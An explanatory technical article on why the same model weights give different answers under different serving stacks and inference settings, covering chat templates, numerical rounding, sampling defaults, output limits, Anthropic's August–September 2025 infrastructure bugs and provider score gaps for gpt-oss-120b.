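# How identical model weights behave differently under different serving stacks and inference settings

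## What runs between a model's weights and its answer

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside that function, called weights. Most current models have billions of them. A saved version of the weights is a checkpoint. Getting an answer from a checkpoint requires loading it onto hardware and running software that receives and formats requests, does the arithmetic, chooses words and sends back the result. This hardware and software make up the serving stack. The settings under which the stack runs the weights, such as how random the choice of words is or how long an answer can be, make up the inference configuration.

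The same weights can run in many serving stacks. If a model's developer (the organisation that trained it) publishes the weights, any company with the hardware can act as a provider, which hosts the model and sells access through its own access point for that model, called an endpoint. A developer that doesn't publish its weights may still run them on more than one kind of machine.

The choice of serving stack can change a model's benchmark scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 programs and services that run language models, then tested five open-weight models on six of the programs, known as engines. Every test used the same prompts and graphics card, with no random sampling of words and one request at a time. In 17 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, the best and worst engines' scores differed by less than six points. The widest gap was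 16.6 points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Differences like these arise at several points between question and answer. Suppose an application asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow and includes a description of a weather service the model may call.

### Routing, template and tokens

Many applications first send a request to a router such as OpenRouter, which passes it to one of many providers. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation, the default method picks a provider at random for each request, with odds based on measured price, speed and reliability. Follow-up messages in a conversation stay with one provider for as long as it keeps the earlier text in its cache. But two separate copies of the Lisbon question can go to different companies, or to different endpoints at the same company,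 since one provider may offer several variants of a model.

Settings can also get lost at this step. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that does not support every parameter in the request, and the provider ignores the unsupported ones. OpenRouter prefers providers that support tools and output formats when a request uses them. A sampling setting may still have no effect unless the customer adds a field that requires support for every parameter.

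The server then has to turn the question, any earlier messages and the tool description into a single sequence of tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. The chat template sets the rules for this conversion, and it has to match the format the developer used in training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, compares two models built from the same base, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other uses a speaker label in front of it. Hugging Face warns that such models do drastically worse with the wrong markers. A template can also end with a marker that opens the model's turn. If the server leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

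One extra token in the prompt can change a model's accuracy. Pape and colleagues fully formatted their prompts before passing them to Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, but Ollama still added a start-of-text token at the front. When they removed it, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 8.34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model. Accuracy did not change for Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such token.

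In many models the template also contains the switch for reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. *Reasoning Outputs*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source engine vLLM, lists reasoning as on by default for the Qwen3 series and off by default for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 4. Whoever runs the server can change the default for all requests with one line in the start command, and an individual request can override that choice. A more general setting, reasoning effort, controls how much a model reasons before and between its answers and actions. For models with an on/off switch in the template, vLLM turns reasoning on when a request sets effort to low, medium or high, and off when it sets effort to none.

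### Computing a score for every token

The engine then runs the tokens through the model's layers, multiplying and adding with the weights, and ends with one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In exact arithmetic, the weights and the input tokens would determine the logits completely. But hardware rounds after each operation, so the logits also depend on the number format and on the order in which the program adds numbers. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning large models, lists the usual differences between two engines, which can remain even when both load the right weights: the precision in which they keep intermediate results, the bound at which they clip large values, and the order in which they round.

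Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how rounding affects Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts. They compared two ways of computing attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The textbook version rounds a large intermediate table to the working precision, a step the faster "fused" version skips. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two versions agreed to within 0.0001 on every score. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in serving, the largest score difference on each prompt averaged 2.08, and the top-scoring token changed on 8% of prompts.

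Batching has a smaller effect in the same experiments. A batch is a group of requests that the hardware processes together, and on a busy server its size changes with the traffic. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top token on 1% of prompts, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded. Wu and Xu found that such changes cluster on prompts where the two leading tokens are almost tied. Average scores can hide these changes because most prompts have one clearly leading token, and rounding does not change which token that is.

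A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Recomputing everything at every step would be very slow, so the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, in a KV cache. An operator can compress this cache to fit more requests into memory, or let requests that begin with the same text share part of it, which is called prefix caching. Pape and colleagues report that several common engines use prefix caching by default. It changes the rounding because the engine then processes the prompt in pieces. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on another engine, llama.cpp. With 198 questions in this version of GPQA, those are net changes of seven questions and one question. The results are good evidence that prefix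 caching changes answers, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse.

### From scores to text

The server still has to choose a token. It first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, and the probabilities become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token, and raising it shifts probability toward the lower-scoring ones. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention it means always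 choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p, a second filter, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens total 91.0%, so the third is dropped and the remaining two rescale to 73.1% and 26.9%. If the server applies temperature first, temperature can change which tokens top-p keeps. At temperature 2, the probabilities would be 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, so the first two would fall short of 90% and all three would be kept.

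The example also shows that rounding can change the greedy choice when the top two tokens have close scores. Here the first token leads the second by one point, so an error that narrows the gap by 0.3 changes the probabilities slightly but does not change the greedy choice. If the lead had been 0.1, the same error would have produced a different word.

When users leave these settings blank, as they often do, the server's defaults apply. vLLM's *OpenAI compatible server* explains that vLLM uses the sampling values the developer recommends in a file next to the weights, if that file exists, unless the operator turns this off when starting the server. Two vLLM servers with the same weights can therefore sample differently for a user who specified nothing. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, Ollama had a less visible default, a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a model less likely to reuse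 tokens. This is a problem for step-by-step mathematics, which often repeats the same numbers. Setting the penalty to 1.0, which disables it, raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. This penalty and the surplus start token, both of which an operator can correct, thus accounted for much of the widest gap in their study, and arithmetic differences for much less.

After the server picks a token, it adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation to pick the next one, so a single different choice changes the input to every later step. On GPQA, the output of Llama 3.1 8B under Ollama diverged from the reference engine's output as early as the twelfth token.

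### Parsing and limits

This loop produces raw text, which the customer does not usually receive unchanged. A parser first separates the reasoning from the answer and looks for tool calls, which are structured requests for outside software to do something. For the Lisbon question, the right output is probably a tool call naming the city and the date. vLLM looks for tool calls only in the answer. If the model writes the call in its reasoning, or the parser splits the text in the wrong place, the application never receives the call and the weather service never runs.

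Tool-call formats differ by model family, and the operator has to pick the right parser from the more than twenty that vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists. Another setting determines how strictly the engine enforces the format. If the request demands a tool call, vLLM restricts the model to output that fits the tool's specification. In "auto" mode, where the model decides whether to call a tool, vLLM doesn't restrict the output and the parser extracts any calls from the text, so the arguments may be malformed. OpenAI's interface has a "strict" option that guarantees the format even in auto mode. vLLM accepts this option for compatibility with software that sends it, but ignores it. Some errors come from the model rather than the stack; according to vLLM, the smaller Llama models often get the format wrong.

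Finally, the model normally ends its response by producing an end marker, but one of two limits may cut it off first. The output limit is the most tokens an endpoint lets a model write, usually including its reasoning. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this includes the response itself, so a long conversation leaves less room for the next answer. Anthropic's Claude models have a window of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the model, and their reasoning tokens count toward both limits. Anthropic's interface reports which limit ended a response, using separate codes listed in *Stop reasons and fallback*. An evaluator who ignores the code may score an incomplete answer as a wrong one.

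How badly this can go is clear from an experiment by Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of serving tests. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and changed only the output limit:

| Output limit (tokens) | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

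A limit of 256 tokens is a plausible setting for short answers, but it lowers this model's score on the mathematics test by over 40 points. With reasoning switched on, accuracy at that limit was even lower, at 8.4%, because the reasoning used up all the tokens and the average answer length was zero. In vLLM, an operator can cap the reasoning separately with a "thinking budget", which inserts the closing marker once the reasoning reaches a set length. This leaves room for an answer but may cut the reasoning off before it is finished.

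### What counts as identical weights

Strictly, two deployments have identical weights if they load the same checkpoint, number for number, at the same precision. This definition is hard to apply to Ollama and llama.cpp, which use their own file format, so someone has to convert the published weights first. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), another comparison of engines, therefore does not count Ollama's converted file as identical, even though it has the same 16-bit precision as the original, and attributes Ollama's differences to both the file and the software. Pape and colleagues treat the converted files as the same model. Their own results suggest that this did little harm for the widest gap, between Ollama at 61.87% and the reference engine at 78.47%. llama.cpp reads the same format as Ollama and scored 78.24%, so the format alone can hardly explain Ollama's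 lower score.

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but introduces rounding error. It is the border case because applying it to the weights changes the stored numbers themselves. Rounding to one common 8-bit format, a variant of FP8, can change a number by up to about 6%. When Wu and Xu rounded the weights of a 28-layer model to that format, the scores shifted by about one unit, as much as the first token's lead in the softmax example. The result is strictly a different file, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that the name tends to stay the same, so a quantized copy of a Llama checkpoint still goes by that checkpoint's name. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by number format, and one of the options is "unknown".

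A provider that serves a model in a low-bit format has not necessarily departed from the original. According to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, has an official deployment guide for weights in FP8, and even these need at least 16 high-end graphics processors for long inputs. A provider that serves Kimi K2 in FP8 is therefore following the developer, but using FP8 for a model released in 16 bits would be a change. The important questions are how far the served model is from the official release and whether the customer knows about the difference.

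Some other changes can look the same from outside, but they alter which model answers or what it has to work with. A provider might swap in a cheaper model or train the weights further. An application's maker might rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, or the agent software that lets a model act in several steps. A customer sees only text. As Wu and colleagues note, testing that text can show that an endpoint departs from what its provider advertises, but cannot prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

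### Two definitions of what a provider serves

If the name and even the weights are not enough, something more has to go into the description. Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, needed such a description because their method, Ventor-QTest, checks endpoints against a trusted installation. They write the provider's advertised claim as

$$C = (m, \nu, q, \phi, \mathcal{E})$$

where *m* is the model family, *ν* the version, *q* the numerical precision, *φ* the decoding and serving parameters, and *E* the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. This is a specification. It sets out what a customer should be getting, and it stays the same until the provider advertises something else.

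Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, start from the buyer's side. They studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and define a "service object":

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

Here *v* is the model variant, *p* the provider, *π* the interface, *W* the context policy, *C* the price list (not the claim above), *L* speed, *R* reliability and *t* the time of measurement. Numerical precision has no separate symbol. Because the definition includes provider and time, the service object can change while the weights stay the same. If a provider shortens the context window, moves to faster software or raises its prices, the buyer gets a different object under the same model name. Strictly, including *t* makes last month's endpoint and today's different objects even if nothing else has changed.

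Price and speed affect answers when a router chooses the provider. OpenRouter's default method responds within minutes when a provider becomes slower or less reliable. The Lisbon question may then go to another company with its own template, number format and parser, even though neither company has changed the weights. The evidence of change over time in Li and colleagues' study is mostly about speed, with several models responding sooner in their last observed week than in their first. Li and colleagues disclose that they work for the routing service that supplied the data.

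Wu and colleagues also account for change over time, but they include it in the route they test and not in the provider's claim. They treat a route as a random process that can switch machines, number formats or software from one period to the next. A provider can match its claim on average and still sometimes depart from it badly, and a customer who tests on a day when it matches will not find out.

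## Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025

For about six weeks in August and September 2025, the quality of Claude models' answers depended partly on which server handled the request. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025), Anthropic attributed this to three separate bugs in its serving stack. The bugs overlapped and affected different models at different times.

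Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good on all of them, so its engineers have to check any infrastructure change on every platform.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers |
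| 12 August | The same misrouting starts on Amazon Bedrock |
| 25 August | A faulty configuration on TPU servers starts to corrupt some output |
| 26 August | New sampling code exposes a compiler bug |
| 27 August | Misrouting starts on Vertex AI |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change increases the misrouting, and complaints surge |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches its worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the faulty TPU configuration |
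| 4 September | Anthropic starts to deploy a routing fix and withdraws the new sampling code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the new sampling code for Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| 18 September | The routing fix is complete on Bedrock |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Sonnet 4 normally had a context window of 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming window of one million. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour of 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic says these requests got degraded answers but does not say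 how much worse the answers were.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than 0.8% or even 16% because it is a share of users, and each user sends many messages. If every request had carried an independent 0.8% risk, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouting after 45 requests. At 16%, the chance would have reached about 30% after two requests.

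Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. The risk of misrouting was therefore not independent from one message to the next. If 1% of the messages in 100 conversations of 20 messages each were misrouted at random, the 20 bad messages would touch about 18 conversations, most of them only once. With perfectly sticky routing, all 20 could fall in a single conversation. Stickiness makes a given user less likely to be affected, but the effect is much worse for those who are. Anthropic hasn't published how the misrouted messages were distributed, so the 30% may include both people who got one poor reply and people who worked with the wrong server all day.

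The cloud platforms had far less misrouting. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004% of requests between 27 August and 16 September. The 16% figure is for one hour, while the Vertex AI figure is for three weeks. But even if all the misrouted Vertex AI requests had fallen within a single hour, with traffic otherwise steady, they would have been only about 0.2% of that hour's requests.

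Anthropic does not say whether the long-context servers ran the same weights as the others. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, a series of posts by an outside reader, presumed that their model had been trained somewhat differently. There is some indirect evidence against this. When the long context window launched on 12 August, Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that customers turned it on with an extra request header. Anthropic had also promised, in a model list that predates Sonnet 4, that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms" and did not change. If that promise also held for Sonnet 4 and its long-context servers, the weights were the same and the configuration caused the difference.

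A long-context configuration can make short answers worse without any change to the weights. Some open-weight models, for example, reach longer windows by rescaling the signals that mark each token's position. Several common engines apply the same rescaling to every input, however short, which can reduce quality on short texts. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its servers did anything similar, so the routing bug is only probably a case of identical weights behaving differently.

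### Thai characters in English answers

There is less doubt about the other two bugs, because Anthropic traced both to software and dealt with them by reversing software changes. On 25 August it deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

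Top-p sampling would not normally stop an error like this, because the fault gave the wrong token a high probability. A misplaced symbol in a long program may be harder to spot than a Thai word in an English paragraph.

The corruption began on 25 August and affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. On 29 August, Anthropic posted a notice blaming the Opus problems on an update to its "inference stack", its name for the serving software. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of that notice, lists "lower intelligence", malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code as possible symptoms. The dates in the notice match those of the TPU fault. If it was the same fault, Anthropic reversed it for Opus 4.1 five days earlier than for Sonnet 4.

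### How the most likely token disappeared

The third bug concerned how the server chooses the next token. Claude usually runs with top-p at 0.99 or 0.999, so the server has to rank tokens by probability to know where to cut off the list. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip and run across dozens, with different chips calculating different probabilities, so ranking the tokens requires coordinating data between chips.

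In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats. Claude's next-token probabilities were in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor natively works in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into chip instructions, could therefore move some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, operations that had to agree on the most likely token were working with differently rounded numbers.

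A simplified, invented example shows how this can remove a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4135. BF16 cannot represent that number exactly, so an operation working in 16 bits rounds it to about 0.4141 and records that as the highest probability. The next operation works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the recorded maximum. It drops the most likely token because 0.4135 is less than 0.4141.

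The compiler was working as designed, since the setting that allows the extra precision is on by default. By 11 August 2025 Anthropic had a short program that reproduced the problem. On 26 August it deployed rewritten sampling code meant to fix the mismatch and improve the handling of tokens near the top-p cutoff. (The postmortem's summary of this bug gives the date as 25 August.) The engineers also removed the December workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

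The workaround had been hiding another bug in approximate top-k, an operation Anthropic's code used to find the *k* most likely tokens quickly. It saves time by allowing errors among the least likely of those tokens, which should hardly affect the text. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

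Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Portugal is" and has four candidates for the next token:

| Next token | Working normally | Top token lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 96% | 0% |
| Porto | 2% | 50% |
| Portugal | 1% | 25% |
| the | 1% | 25% |

The three remaining tokens had a combined probability of 4%, so the server multiplies each by 25 to restore the total to 100%. The model had put nearly all the probability on the right answer, but the server can no longer choose it as the next word. Setting the temperature to zero would not help, because the server would then choose Porto every time the fault occurred. If the model had been choosing among five good, equally likely opening words for a poem, a reader would not have noticed that one was missing.

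Losing the top token therefore does the most damage where the model is most certain, as with a well-known fact or the closing bracket in a line of code. Ordinary rounding error, by contrast, mainly changed the choice in Wu and Xu's experiments when two tokens were almost tied. If the server lost the top token only once in every 1,000 steps, a 500-token answer would still have a 39% chance of containing at least one such loss. The real rate is unknown because Anthropic gives no figures for the second and third bugs.

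The fault was also hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When Anthropic ran its test case on a CPU instead of a TPU, the results were correct.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' reports about that model matched the bug. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, listed Sonnet 4 as affected on 9 September. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model, but they withdrew the code as a precaution.

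As a lasting fix, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, whose performance penalty turned out to be much smaller than it had once been. It also moved some other operations to 32-bit precision and worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler. The new code is slightly less efficient and can treat tokens near the top-p cutoff a little differently, so the fix itself could change the output of the same weights. Anthropic says that in rare cases users may benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

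### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and deploy a change to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was mainly because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model writes one wrong word in the middle of a calculation but later corrects it, a benchmark that checks only the final answer will record a success.

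Noise in a benchmark score can hide routing errors like these. Suppose a model usually gets 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, four questions are affected, and the score falls by only 0.8 points even if all four answers change from right to wrong. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, 80 questions would be misrouted. If one in ten of those answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by 1.6 points, still less than one standard error.

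A canary group has a similar weakness, since a small group produces few examples of a rare fault. It would also have done little to catch the top-k bug if its traffic did not produce the batch sizes that triggered the bug. The increase in misrouting on 29 August came from a load-balancing change unrelated to the model. Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect that day's surge in complaints with the change.

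Anthropic includes safety evaluations among its usual checks but doesn't report any safety results for the affected traffic, so it is unknown whether the bugs changed how often Claude refused harmful requests. The postmortem is about quality in general, and its concrete examples are stray characters and broken code.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to find or reproduce a bug. They had to rely heavily on user reports, which were inconsistent and looked like random variation. One person might see Thai characters, another a weaker answer from Sonnet 4, and a third nothing wrong.

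Some outside engineers thought that better tests would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only prints its output, and that its planned remedies rely mainly on more evaluations. This is a fair criticism of the top-k code, where a test could compare the fast result with an exact sort. But a test that runs the operation alone could still miss a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes and depends on neighbouring operations. Unit tests of the routing rules might have caught the first bug more easily, though Anthropic has not published enough about those rules for outsiders to know.

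InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running on three hardware platforms was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Three platforms give Anthropic more to check, but they also limited the damage in this case, since the two TPU bugs did not reach customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Tests that go through the same router as customers' requests can catch routing errors that tests on a separate, correctly configured machine would miss. Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

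These measures did not end late detection. When users complained about changes to Claude Code in early 2026, Anthropic's internal use and evaluations again did not reproduce the issues at first.

### Users' suspicions and Anthropic's denial

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes this speculation and the examples of poor answers that developers shared on Reddit, X and YouTube in late August. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, one commenter was certain that Anthropic had degraded Claude on purpose because it was running out of capacity or losing money. Another guessed that the cause was a badly tuned method for speeding up text generation.

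*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post of 9 September, noted that Anthropic had tightened usage limits on Claude Code on 28 August, while Claude's quality was declining. It challenged Anthropic to prove that the two were unrelated by publishing change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a postmortem that gave many of the dates and some of the percentages, but no change logs. The company wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and attributed the problems that users reported to infrastructure bugs alone.

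The users were right that quality had fallen. This was not obvious at the time because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). The users were also partly right about the role of efficiency measures. The second bug came from an optimization for speed, and the third from an operation that Anthropic used because it was faster than the exact one. Anthropic had said in its notice of 29 August that it often changes its software to make the models more efficient, always intending to keep the same quality. By this account, Anthropic did not intend the loss of quality.

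The details of the bugs fit an accident better than a plan. Putting Thai words into English answers saves no money, and sending short requests to servers built for very long ones is an unlikely way to cut costs. But the evidence cannot rule out some other, deliberate change in the same weeks. The routing percentages come from Anthropic's own records. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so they could not set up a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from the API. At most, they could have sent the same prompts many times to both the Claude API and Bedrock in late August. A consistent difference would have revealed a fault in one of them, but not its cause.

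The users' evidence is also limited, because a collection of bad answers shows that something may be wrong, but sampling produces some bad answers even when everything works. The 9 September post also called Opus 4.1 unusable, citing as one example that it lost track of a 7,000-word document. Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model at the time and eventually confirmed a fault only for 25 to 28 August. Without the prompts, dates and repeated runs, nobody can say whether that fault, an undiscovered one or the model's ordinary limitations caused the problem with the document.

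Anthropic had faced similar complaints before. In April 2024, its employee Jason Clinton replied that the model was a file that never changed, that every server loaded the same file and ran exactly the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could occur (quoted in Willison 2024). The events of 2025 showed that the serving software could drift while the model file stayed the same. Anthropic's current documentation, *Model IDs and versioning*, guarantees that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

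## gpt-oss-120b at different providers

Unlike Claude, gpt-oss-120b has weights that anyone can download. OpenAI released this reasoning model in August 2025, and about ten companies were soon selling access to it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that host them, gave each provider's endpoint the same mathematics exam. This was the 2025 AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), which has 30 problems. Each endpoint took it 32 times with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on 15 August and again on 20 August, after some providers had fixed faults:

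| Provider | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

These scores are no longer current, but they show that gaps between providers can have very different causes. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its 36.7% score comes from different weights. Excluding CompactifAI, the spread on 15 August was 13.3 points, or four problems out of 30.

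Azure was at the bottom of that range. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft had fixed this by the time Willison wrote, and Azure's median rose by four problems.

Amazon's lower score had no public explanation at the time. Durner noted in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's Bedrock platform also trailed the leading provider by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of the graduate science test, and by 4.9 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A different provider led on each benchmark. Comparing Bedrock with the leader on each test somewhat overstates the gap, since the leader probably had some luck. Bedrock's scores later improved.

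### Failed requests and changed answers

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested the open models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, a Qwen3 model and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond at many providers. It ran gpt-oss-120b at all three of its reasoning effort levels. Only the provider changed, and each score was the average of four runs. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

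This scoring rule explains some of the largest gaps. Several providers returned rate-limit errors, which occur when a customer sends more requests than the provider will currently accept. The problem was worst for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, where it affected six providers. If a model answers 77% of questions correctly but a provider permanently rejects 10% of the requests, the score falls to 69.3%, even though the answers that do arrive are as accurate as before.

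Epoch AI doesn't normally use this rule for its public benchmark results, where it reruns failed requests until no errors remain. It considers the rule fair for judging providers, since an evaluator has to deal with the errors somehow. But a score computed under the rule reflects both how often the endpoint works and how well the model answers.

Other requests came back empty or incomplete. At AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter), some answers stopped before they reached the output limit. SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras enforced lower output limits than they advertised, which cut answers off even when Epoch AI had requested more tokens. A few requests ran past a ten-minute time limit. Epoch AI also left some providers out of individual tests because their limits were too low. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, but Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras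 allowed fewer.

A lost setting is harder to notice than the problems above, which the customer can at least in principle see. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b scored the same there at low, medium and high effort. The answers were complete and came with no error message. An evaluator who tested only high effort would have recorded a valid-looking score for a setting that was never applied. The fault lay in the connection between the two companies, so a test sent directly to Bedrock might have given a different result.

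An evaluator can retry a rate-limited request later, or leave out the failed questions and still get a fair estimate if the errors are random. Retrying doesn't help when the effort setting is lost, because the new answer is also produced at the wrong effort.

Cut-off answers are harder to score fairly because a length limit mostly affects hard questions, which need the most reasoning. For example, a model that gets 90% of 80 easy questions and 40% of 20 hard ones right scores 80% overall. If an output limit cuts off its answers to all 20 hard questions, counting them as wrong gives 72%, which is the accuracy a customer of that endpoint gets. Leaving them out gives 90%, which overstates the accuracy of both the endpoint and the model.

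Occasionally the model itself caused an answer to hit the limit. Epoch AI saw a few "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its response until it runs out of tokens. A doom loop produces the same stop code as a long but sensible answer that hits the limit, so an evaluator has to read the text to tell them apart.

Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. It attributes this to launch bugs that providers fix over time. But evaluators want results as soon as a model appears, when the serving software is least reliable.

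### How much of a gap is noise

Two runs of the same model on the same endpoint rarely get exactly the same score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a score *p* on *n* questions. With a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this gives the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 / 198, or about 3 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points, since both contain noise. A gap would have to exceed roughly 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Averaging four runs per provider halves this to about 4 points.

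Comparing many providers makes a large gap between the best and worst more likely, and chance alone can produce that gap. If ten equally good endpoints were each run on the test once, the best and worst scores would differ by about 9 points on average. With four runs each, the average gap would still be 4 to 5 points.

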